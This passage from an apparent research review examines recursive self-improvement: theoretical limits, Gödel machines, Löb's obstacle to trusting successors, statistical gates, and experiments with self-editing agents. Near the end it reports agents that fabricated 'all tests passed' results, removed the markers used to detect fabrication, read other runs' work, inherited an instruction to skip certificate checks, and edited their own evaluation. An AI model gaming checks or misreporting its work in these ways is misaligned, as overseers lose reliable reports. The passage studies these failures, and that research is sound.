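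$$K(P_n) \le K(P_1) + O(\log n)$$

The number one million takes only 20 binary digits to write, so a million rounds of self-improvement add little more than 20 bits of information. Yampolskiy concluded that a self-improving system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

A limit on how much information a program can gain, in Mahoney's sense, does not seem to imply a similar limit on its ability. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but nobody can work those moves out from the rules in any reasonable time. A program that gets better at working out what its starting information implies can gain a great deal of ability and almost no information. The bound does limit a sealed program, but it stops applying as soon as the program reads new data, runs an experiment or asks a person, so it is weak evidence about a program with a laboratory.

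Yampolskiy also sketched a proof that self-improvement is impossible. He reasoned that if a program can't solve a problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was one step in the solution. The original program could therefore solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. Informally, any program able to produce a more intelligent one must already be as intelligent as the one it produces. But this treats everything a program might eventually do as something it can do now. By the same reasoning, a program hasn't improved if it writes itself a better search method and finishes in an hour a task that would have taken a century.

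The practical obstacles on his list are more troubling than the proofs. A change may make a program better at chess and worse at poker, and someone has to decide whether that counts as an improvement. A program also needs a test of intelligence above its own level to judge its successors, and nobody knows how to build one. Small bugs that do no harm at first may accumulate from version to version until they corrupt the program's judgement of its own changes. None of these obstacles sets a specific limit on self-improvement, though they could stop a given system early.

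Yampolskiy conceded that present systems are "probably very far" from the ultimate limits. A program that stopped improving at those limits would still look superintelligent to people.

He also proposed that all self-improving systems aiming at superintelligence would end up with the same design. If intelligence has a maximum, programs with different starting points would eventually reach it. They would then shrink their code to run faster, until each arrived at the smallest program with that level of ability. He expected this program to be a practical approximation of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfectly rational agent that no real computer can run.

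Yampolskiy called his convergence claim both a theory and a theorem, but he offered a thought experiment rather than a proof. He acknowledged that programs would not converge if intelligence has no maximum, if several smallest programs tie, or if the programs specialise in different environments. The step from fast code to small code is also doubtful, because some of the shortest programs try every possibility and are impractically slow. Even if he is right, convergence gives little support to the case for gradual improvement. He thought it would lead to a single decision-maker in control of everything, and it does not determine how quickly the first program would reach the point of convergence.

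### Where the "self" begins and ends

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. The answer was simple for Eurisko, but a language model that helps to build its successor also relies on engineers, other firms' chips, and data that people wrote or graded. On this view, the self-improving system is more like a company than a program, and it can improve only as fast as its slowest essential part allows.

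Salvaggio's main concern is the signal used to judge whether such a loop is improving. Much recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a problem, software marks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. This works well for code, and Salvaggio does not dismiss the results. But progress on work that software can mark does not imply progress on the judgement that research also requires, such as deciding which question to ask or when to abandon an approach. AI agents have so far done poorly at open-ended research that requires such judgement.

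He compares a closed loop to a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker, which turns any sound into a howl. Agents with the same training tend to converge on the same ideas, so the loop needs varied input from outside. Hall makes the same point about communities, and it fits Mahoney's bound on sealed programs. The argument counts against a closed loop but not a fast one, since a laboratory can keep feeding in new data and experimental results.

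Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect a slower transformation for a different reason. They think people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine the pace of AI's effects on society more than AI's abilities will. They still accept that AI is transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to be planning ways to measure it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate species.

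Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They treat this bottleneck as something deliberate reform can ease, and go further than many sceptics by asking how institutions could shorten the trials safely, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations.

They describe their opponents as technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles. Yudkowsky gave a more specific reply in 2008, in an exchange about automated factories. Automating one step brings only a small gain while people still do the others, because the whole process can't run at full speed until no people are left in it. On this view, we should expect slow progress while people are still involved, shortly before a sudden acceleration. The reply is stronger for work inside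 an AI laboratory than outside it. A company can let an AI choose its experiments without asking a medical regulator, though it can't get more chips just by deciding to. Kapoor and colleagues' claim is about society, so it could be true even if an AI improved very rapidly inside one company.

### What would count for or against each objection

Conitzer argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement, so any list of tests is provisional. Hanson's view gains support if rivals reproduce a leader's advances within months, or if the leader's progress depends heavily on outside ideas and components. It would lose support if one laboratory cut itself off from other people's research and still extended its lead year after year. Observers would need to check that the lead came from the AI's own work, because a company can also get ahead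 by buying more chips. Either could explain the oligopoly Lambert describes.

No experiment will overturn the theorems, but experiments can help show how far away the ceilings are. Programs have beaten the best human chess players for decades, so the limit in chess, at least, lies above human ability. A nearby general ceiling would be more likely if quite different systems all levelled off at about the same point despite a steady supply of data and computing power. Researchers could test Hall's claim about communities by giving the same open problems to many copies of one model and to an equally capable group of different models. If the copies got stuck where the mixed group did not, that would suggest that adding more copies is a poor substitute for variety. A single model that repeatedly overturned its own basic assumptions would be evidence against Hall's claim.

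The key evidence on the objection about the self is how well AI does work that no program can grade. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on that work and on tasks with checkable answers, and they plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research as models improve. Much of Salvaggio's case will fail if expert reviewers begin to accept the results and laboratories find they can let AI choose the experiments without losing speed. The claim about institutions has to be tested outside the laboratories. Several years of rapid AI progress with little change in how long it takes to approve a drug would support it. If such delays suddenly shrank dramatically without the reforms that Kapoor and colleagues call for, that would be strong evidence against it.

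## Can a program prove that its own rewrite is safe?

Yampolskiy's list of obstacles included small bugs that accumulate from version to version until they corrupt a program's ability to evaluate its own changes. A program could avoid this by accepting a change only after proving mathematically that the change was worth making. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber set out a complete design for such a program. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose theorems on what a mathematical system can prove about itself turned out to cause one of the design's deepest problems.

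### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

A Gödel machine starts with a solver, which interacts with the outside world and may be any existing learning program, even a poor one. A proof searcher runs alongside it, working from axioms, or statements assumed to be true, that describe the hardware, the machine's starting code and whatever its designers know about the environment. A utility function gives each situation a value, usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime. Computing time counts against this value, including time spent searching for proofs.

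The code can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as a program can print its own text. The searcher tries out many short programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or by applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, so an invalid proof can't arise. Such a program may also write down a candidate rewrite of the machine. The machine carries out the rewrite if the proof ends in a theorem of this form, where *u* is the utility function and *t* is a moment in the near future:

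$$u(\text{run the rewrite at } t) > u(\text{keep searching at } t)$$

The machine checks that time *t* has not already passed, waits until then, and hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite made this way is "globally optimal". The proof is short because the right-hand side of the inequality already covers every rewrite the searcher might find later. Suppose the searcher finds a modest improvement at noon and would find a far better one at one o'clock if left alone. If the modest change would rule out the better one, the inequality is false and the machine keeps searching.

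"Optimal" therefore means that rewriting now is better than continuing to search, according to the machine's own utility function and axioms. The new program need not be the best one possible. The guarantee also assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it means little if the axioms describe the world wrongly. A machine that never finds a suitable proof never changes, which is consistent with the theorem.

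### Why nobody has built a useful one

The search for proofs would take far too long. The searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to a starting probability for each, which falls steeply with the program's length. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 100 instructions has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the search could take about 10¹⁰⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber showed that the search has the best possible order of growth as problems get harder, but that result ignores constant factors such as this 10¹⁰⁰. A Gödel machine could in principle replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would have to use the slow searcher to find the proof for that change.

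The axioms are also hard to supply. Schmidhuber's examples of easy proofs concern small, fully described situations. In one, the machine earns the most reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its solver starts with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof shows that it should skip the set-up and press the lever. Nobody can write comparable axioms describing a language model's users, or derive from axioms what a new set of training examples will do to the model's weights. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, point to the difficulty of obtaining the right model and proof for a complex learning system. Uncertainty alone doesn't rule out a proof, since axioms can include probabilities. Better theorem provers would shorten the search for a proof, but someone would still have to supply axioms that describe the world.

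Even with unlimited computing power, the machine would have to ignore some good rewrites, because Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replied that people can't do much either when no proof of a rewrite's value exists. But people often adopt unproven changes because they can try them out. According to Zhang and colleagues, working systems, including several with "Gödel" in their names, have also replaced proof with statistical estimates and benchmark scores.

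### Löb's theorem and the successor

Even if someone solved these practical problems, a program that relies on proofs would have trouble approving a successor that also relies on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A "tiling" agent will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

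The obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a proof system, meaning a set of axioms together with rules of logic. Write *T* ⊢ φ for "*T* proves the statement φ", and □ₜφ for the statement "there is a proof of φ in *T*". For any *T* that includes ordinary arithmetic, Löb's theorem is:

$$\text{if}\quad T \vdash (\Box_T\,\varphi \to \varphi), \quad\text{then}\quad T \vdash \varphi$$

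In words, if *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true", then *T* can already prove φ. This is surprising because the quoted statement seems harmless, like something any sound system should be able to prove for every φ. If *T* could do that, it could prove everything, including 0 = 1. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

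Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, showed exactly where this stops a self-improving program. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group in Berkeley where Yudkowsky also worked. Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it doesn't fully trust. The component may suggest another action, but the agent takes it only if it comes with a valid proof in *T* that the action is at least as good as the default. Now the component suggests building a successor that works in the same way and also relies on *T*. We can assume that the successor's default action is acceptable. The agent then has to reason as follows:

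1. By reading the successor's code, the agent proves that the successor will either take its default action or take an action that *T* proves to be at least as good.
2. If the successor takes the default action, nothing is lost.
3. If it takes some other action, the agent knows only that a proof in *T* will exist. To conclude that the action really will be at least as good, the agent needs to prove "if *T* proves that this action is at least as good, then it is", for every action the successor might take.
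4. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this only if it already proves that every one of those actions is at least as good as the default. That would make the default the worst possible choice, which is generally false.

So a sound *T* can't supply the step, and the agent has to reject a successor that may be safe. The agent could check any particular proof the successor showed it, but the difficulty is that it has to approve all the successor's future proofs in advance. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes this as having to "globally affirm" whatever the second agent may judge.

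In this model, an agent that leaves its code alone is also choosing a successor, one identical to itself. If it can't approve a copy of itself, it can't use this argument to justify staying as it is either.

Fallenstein and Soares argued that Gödel machines face the same obstacle and another, stranger one. To rewrite itself, a Gödel machine must prove that the rewrite is strictly better than continuing to search. But it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, its searcher could "prove" anything, and might by luck adopt the best possible program. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that a rewrite is better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber's lever example seems to avoid these obstacles because the new program only presses a lever, which earns the most reward possible from that moment on and requires no further reasoning that the old program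 would have to trust.

### How trust runs out

Adding the missing principle to *T* as an axiom would let the agent assume that whatever its successor proves is true, but by Löb's theorem the resulting system would be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the harm this could do with what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when or by whom. It can press the button now or leave it for the next moment, when it will be in exactly the same situation. If it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will eventually be pressed. The agent trusts such proofs, so it concludes that waiting is safe. It draws the same conclusion at every later moment and never presses the button.

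An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't make this mistake because it doesn't trust its later self in this way, so it presses the button immediately. A good solution must allow safe rewrites without allowing endless delay.

The simplest escape is for each agent to trust only a weaker system than its own. Let *T*₀ be ZFC. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the principle that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same principle about *T*₁, and so on:

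$$T_{n+1} = T_n + \left(\Box_{T_n}\,\varphi \to \varphi \ \text{ for every } \varphi\right)$$

An agent that uses *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, because *T*₇ contains the principle that step 3 requires. That successor can approve another that uses *T*₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses *T*₀ and can't justify an eighth in this way. Starting higher only delays this. An agent that starts with *T*₁₀₀₀ and rewrites itself every hour will reach *T*₀ in about six weeks. Each version can also prove less than the one before, even though the program is meant to become more capable.

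### Partial repairs

Fallenstein found an endless sequence of sound proof systems in which each one trusts the next, so an agent can move along it without reaching a last one. The trust covers only claims that something holds at every time step, where a computer can check each step. Such claims are useful for safety, and an example is "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world". Fallenstein and Soares outlined how to extend the method to an agent that maximises reward over time, but they still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency* called the constructions proposed for this purpose "clever" but "nonstandard".

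Other researchers replaced proof with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues described a system that gives a probability to every statement, including statements about its own probabilities. Its estimates of those probabilities can be as precise as desired but not exact, which prevents a contradiction. But no computer could run the system, and Fallenstein and Soares reported that an agent built on it can fall into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

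*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that a computer can run to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The algorithm refines these probabilities as it computes for longer, and it learns to predict them. Roughly, no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from its odds. A program can use it to form reasonable beliefs about calculations it has not finished, such as what its successor will do, but the algorithm does not determine which successor the program should approve. The algorithm's early probabilities can also be almost arbitrary.

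The problem is also harder because a program can't predict in detail what a more intelligent successor will do. If it could, it would already be as intelligent as the successor. Researchers call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A program that improves itself therefore has to trust its successor based on general facts about how the successor reasons, without simulating it. Fallenstein and Soares called this "Vingean reflection" in a 2015 report. They note in the abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, doesn't capture this kind of reasoning. They studied agents that use proofs because such agents were the best available model of it.

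*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to expected utility and proves several tiling theorems for it. The easiest result concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in one enormous calculation. This agent has no reason to modify itself later, but it also never has to trust a later decision. In a more realistic result, the agent knows only that its later choices will follow its decision rule, as the Vingean principle requires. This result needs strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one response, and the agent must in effect know how good its best future choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. They describe their results as sketches. The theorems show only that an agent has no motive to override its own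 later decisions, not that it can recognise a better design.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three common assumptions. These are that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes whatever logic can prove. Together with sentences that refer to themselves, these assumptions are enough to derive Löb's theorem. The paper offers two alternative logics that avoid the theorem.

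Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the problem, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for systems with limited resources. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives this version from a weaker assumption about how efficiently a system can check its own proofs. This version can also help programs cooperate. If two copies of a program each cooperate only after finding a short enough proof that the other will cooperate, both find the proof and cooperate. The copies can trust each other because the statement they have to prove becomes true once they prove it, whereas proving "My successor's next action will be safe" doesn't make it true.

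### Proof against testing

A practical engineer might reply that this question doesn't matter, because real systems will test their changes. Fallenstein and Soares conceded in 2015 that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. Today's self-modifying programs accept changes based on test results, even when their work is mathematics. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own methods for proving theorems. A fixed copy of the proof checker Lean checks each proof, since the agent can't be trusted to report its own successes. These checks don't prove that the rewritten agent is safe.

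Wu and colleagues show how strict testing can be. They compare each candidate with the current version on fresh test cases and accept it only if the evidence is strong enough. Over a long series of rewrites, small risks of error add up. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of being a mistake, a million rewrites have a 63% chance of including at least one. Wu and colleagues therefore divide a fixed error budget among all the attempts. With a total budget δ, one rule gives attempt number *k* the share

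$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

These shares never add up to more than δ. If δ is 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, and so on. The chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement therefore stays below 5%.

Such confidence takes a great deal of evidence. Wu and colleagues give a formula for one simple test, by which about 236,000 comparisons are enough for a 90% chance of accepting the first candidate if it is one percentage point better. For the hundredth candidate, the figure is about 500,000. Some tests need less evidence, but careless testing is risky. In an experiment on settings for a numerical method, Wu and colleagues accepted changes after a quick check on eight sample problems. With the permitted error set at one in a thousand, 76.5% of the 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that brought no improvement, whether harmless or harmful.

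A statistical guarantee applies only to one fixed way of scoring and one source of test cases, and a more capable successor may do things that matter but that neither covers. The tester doesn't always have to understand what it is grading, since even a beginner can see who won a game of chess, but this works only when the result appears soon and someone can repeat the trial. Schmidhuber made the same point in favour of proofs, because if a program's value is the reward it earns over its whole life, fully testing one version takes up its whole life.

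Pu and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how a fault can get past later tests. Roesner and Kohno gave Hyperagents, a system that edits its own improvement procedure, tasks involving websites with unverified security certificates. The system added a standing instruction to skip the check that a website is genuine. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

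Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no automatic gate can be perfect, whether it relies on tests or on proofs. A gate is any procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed change. A proposed change could contain a copy of the gate, run that copy on its own code, and then behave badly if the gate accepts the change and well if the gate rejects it. The gate must therefore either accept a bad change or reject a good one. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help.

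Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem. It does not rule out a gate that never accepts a bad change, as long as the gate sometimes rejects good ones. A Gödel machine with a time limit on its search would be such a gate if its axioms were true. Tests can again give guarantees when the gate runs a limited number of candidates for a limited time, but the guarantees cover only the score in those limited tests. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which that score rises at every step while the program's true quality falls.

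Wu and colleagues also require that the program be unable to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of its error budget. Lenat had to protect part of Eurisko for much the same reason. This restriction makes the accepted changes easier to trust, but it removes the complete freedom to rewrite that defines a Gödel machine. If the program later needs a better evaluator, the original guarantee doesn't cover that change.

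Proofs have a similar gap, because they establish only the property that someone has written down. A proof can cover every possible input to a piece of code, which no set of tests can do, but nobody has a formal definition of safety for a program that acts in the world. Fallenstein and Soares expected self-improving AIs to use formal logic more narrowly, when they need very high confidence in a specific property of a future version's source code. For example, a program could prove that a new version can't write to the evaluator's files, but it would still have to test whether the new weights had made it better at research.

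## What programs that rewrite their own code have achieved

Since 2023, researchers have built programs that rewrite their own code and keep the versions that do well in tests. Nearly all of them edit only the scaffold around a language model, not the model's weights. Their scores have often risen substantially. There is much less evidence that they also got better at improving themselves, which is the kind of gain a takeoff would need.

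### The first self-editing agents

Eric Zelikman and colleagues presented the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, in 2023. It started with an "improver", a program that uses a language model to write better versions of other programs. STOP ran the improver on its own code and judged each new improver by the quality of the programs it produced. A year later, Yin and colleagues presented Gödel Agent, a single program that both solves tasks and replaces parts of its own code while running. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent's aim as searching the entire range of possible agent designs.

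*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out a weakness in both designs. The tasks a program practises on may not call for the skills it needs to edit itself. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Robeyns and colleagues built in 2025, largely avoids this because it practises on programming. Editing an agent is a programming task, so getting better at programming should also make an agent better at editing itself.

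SICA always builds on its best version so far. This is risky because it may reach a version that no small change improves, even though a quite different design would do much better. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses the same kind of agent and practises on code for the same reason, but it keeps an archive of earlier versions and can build on any of them.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The archive starts with a single agent built around Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round adds at most one new agent to the archive.

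The round begins with the choice of a parent. If an agent has solved a share α of its test tasks and already has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of an agent with no children that solves only a fifth of its tasks. No weight reaches zero, so the search can always go back to an old and unpromising version.

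Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It reads the log of the failed task, the parent's attempted fix, the hidden tests and their results. It then proposes one change that should make the agent a better programmer in general, written as a request that a software engineer might receive.

The parent carries out this request on its own code. Agent 24's parent, for example, had an editing tool that could change a file only by overwriting all of it. The parent replaced overwriting with a command that swaps one passage for another and makes no change if the passage is missing or appears more than once. It also wrote tests for the new command. Many later improvements built on agent 24.

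The system then tests the child on 10 tasks from a coding benchmark, and on 50 more if the child can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, a child that solves over 40% of these tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140. Finally, the system stores every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. About half of the children met this condition. In the SWE-bench run, two of the eventual winner's ancestors scored below their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

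### What eighty rounds produced

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Among open-source agents designed by people and checked by the benchmark's organisers, the best solved 51% of the same tasks. On Polyglot, a benchmark of shorter exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were ones a good engineer might make, such as finer control over editing, several attempts at each task, and a second model to choose the best attempt.

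Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best version, as SICA does | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |

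The third row matters most for the theory of seed AI. In that version the improver never changed, yet the SWE-bench score rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the gain therefore required only a fixed editor and a growing stock of code, not self-improvement in the strict sense. The other 11 points are some evidence that better agents make better edits, as is the finding that 51% of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every edit.

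However, the full run cost more than twice as much as the run with the fixed improver, which cost about $10,000. Both versions had the same number of rounds rather than the same budget. A larger budget might not have helped the fixed improver much, since its gains tapered off early.

The best agent kept much of its advantage when Zhang and colleagues replaced its model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting scaffold solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. But the scaffold that evolved on Polyglot barely helped other models. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Some of its changes probably compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini, the smaller OpenAI model used for the tests in that run.

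The agents could not change the model's weights, the instructions for the diagnosis, the rule for choosing parents or the tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later agents could rewrite the code that trains their models, but they did not try this because of the cost. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor by other researchers, changed the rule for choosing parents. It rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, since an agent that is mediocre at programming may still have excellent descendants.

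### Hyperagents and the editable improver

Practising on programming works as a shortcut only if the user wants an agent for programming. Getting better at writing poetry does not make an agent better at editing its own code. Jenny Zhang, who had led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, addressed this with a new team, mostly at Meta. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program, which can edit both. The improving part can look through the whole archive and its past results, and decides for itself what to change.

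This freedom brought no advantage in programming. The new design's score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, slightly below the original machine's result. The new design did better on tasks that the original had not been built for, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Another task was to write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while it is trained to move. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and the final test asked for a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. In nearly all the runs, the new design produced rewards that made the robot jump, while the older design's rewards often only made it stand tall.

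Accuracy at predicting acceptances rose from zero to 71%, against 63% for an existing human-designed reviewing agent. The starting agent scored zero because it failed to give its answers in the required format, so part of the rise came from learning that format. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the original machine to each task by hand, it reached 59%, which was not significantly different statistically from 71%. The program therefore performed about as well after editing its own improver as its predecessor did after experts customised it.

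The strongest evidence that the improver itself got better comes from a transfer test. Zhang and colleagues moved programs that had evolved on paper review and robotics to a new subject, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They froze the improver, gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader, and measured the gain in accuracy. They also moved the two parts separately, which showed which one was responsible for the gain. The figures are medians of five runs.

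| What the new run inherited | Gain in accuracy after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| The part that does the task | 10 points |
| The improver | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

This is close to the controlled comparison of old and new improvers that Pu and colleagues ask for. The evolved improver clearly did better than the old one. It had written a tool that tracked scores from round to round, and a memory for recording what it had learned. In one entry, it noted that generation 55 judged papers accurately but too harshly, and that generation 64 was better balanced. In another, it noted that a later change had gone too far and made the reviewer accept 94% of papers. The program was doing some of the work that Lenat had to do himself when he went through Eurisko's results every morning.

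The test compared the new improver with a very weak baseline, because the old improver was deliberately simple and the grader it started from again failed on format. The new improver's advantage also shrank over time. When Zhang and colleagues let the improver keep changing for 200 rounds, programs with the inherited improver reached 64% and programs that started from nothing reached 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. The better improver produced a good grader sooner, but not clearly a better one. The model's weights, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents all stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

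### AIDE² and the ignition test

An improver that skilled people had spent years developing would be harder to beat. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one available for *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, because their company, Weco AI, sells a research agent that its engineers had developed over two years. Their system, AIDE², uses this agent to rewrite a simpler one.

The simpler agent does small pieces of AI research, such as training a model to reach a target or improving an algorithm. It gets a fixed amount of money for each task, so it can't raise its score just by computing for longer. It sees only a public score as it works. The system uses a private score, based on data the agent never sees, to decide whether to keep a rewrite.

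In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the private score from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the company's own agent. The last of the seven, called AIDE₈₅ because it came at step 85, also matched or beat the company's agent on four benchmarks that were not used to select rewrites. One was to speed up progress in an unfamiliar field by improving the core of a physics-based weather forecasting program. On that benchmark, the two evolved agents that Srikanth and colleagues tested found the same kind of solution in every run, while the company's agent came close to it at most once.

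AIDE₈₅ differs from its ancestor mainly in how it searches. The ancestor nearly always refined its best solution, while AIDE₈₅ divides its effort among five strategies, from cautious changes to complete rewrites, and every five steps tries a different strategy on the best solution so far. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full record, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for new attempts. Not all of the new code is useful, since one rule meant to guard against lucky scores never changed a choice when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it.

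Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next. But the company's agent proposed every rewrite in the main run, so no accepted change improved the agent proposing them. Of two further runs of the same kind, one kept two rewrites and the other kept four.

They tested the stricter kind of recursion separately, in what they call an ignition test. They used the version from step 47, in place of the company's agent, to drive further rewriting. Each driver did three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final scores were 0.780 for the evolved driver and 0.782 for the company's agent. The evolved driver got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the company's agent, but three runs are too few to establish that it was faster, and more would have been too expensive.

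The two transfer experiments can be reconciled because they compared against different baselines. Hyperagents improved on a bare-bones improver, while AIDE² roughly equalled an expert one. Neither result shows a program that has surpassed its makers at designing improvers and then used that advantage.

Rising scores may not show whether a program has become better at improving code or is just starting from better code. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, separated the two in a study where an unchanging language model wrote and repaired control programs for a simulated robot. In all eight comparisons, a session that revised the previous program produced a better one than a session that started from scratch. Most of the advantage remained when the model received the old program without the usual feedback on how it had performed. A program can therefore improve round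 after round simply because each revision starts from a better draft, as in what Yudkowsky called weak self-improvement.

### Higher scores without better work

A self-editing program can also raise its score without doing its task any better. The clearest case comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. In long sessions, the underlying model sometimes produced made-up results for tools it had not run, including reports that all tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues set the machine to fix this problem and scored each agent on how rarely it happened. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after two rounds of edits because it had removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect made-up results.

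Zhang and colleagues hid the code that detected the problem from the agents. When they left it visible, this kind of gaming was more common. Bai and colleagues had similar trouble with models that could run commands freely. Some of these models read the work of other runs until the researchers isolated them. Pu and colleagues cite a study by Song and colleagues in which the scores used to accept changes rose while correctness by an outside measure fell.

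Such results occur because the search keeps any change that raises the score, whether it makes a real improvement or exploits a loophole. Eurisko's rule H59 scored well for the same reason, by assigning itself credit for other rules' discoveries. Loopholes may even be easier to find than improvements, as the perfect score after two edits suggests.

Gaming can become less common as a program evolves. Srikanth and colleagues gave their agents a task outside the training set, writing fast code for graphics processors, and checked whether speed gains in an isolated test held up when the code ran in real model training. The first version gamed the test in 55% of cases, AIDE₈₅ in 32%, and the company's agent in 39%. They don't know which rewrites were responsible for the drop, but one candidate is a standing instruction in AIDE₈₅'s prompts, which reminds the model that its score will depend on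 hidden data and that general solutions are safer.

AIDE₈₅ also contains a fix the agent made to part of its own evaluation, a scoring script that had been marking every test case as failed whenever a single one failed. The fix was harmless, but an agent that can repair part of its evaluation may also be able to weaken it.

A system that accepts rewrites based on benchmark scores needs at least two separate sets of tests, one that guides the search and another that has no influence on it. Even scores obtained without cheating are misleading if the system picks the highest of many, since some useless rewrites will look like improvements by chance. Srikanth and colleagues warn that accepting one such rewrite can derail the rest of a run. Fresh tests catch the error, but a held-out benchmark stops being fresh once developers start choosing between systems by their results on it.

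### Self-improvement without a score

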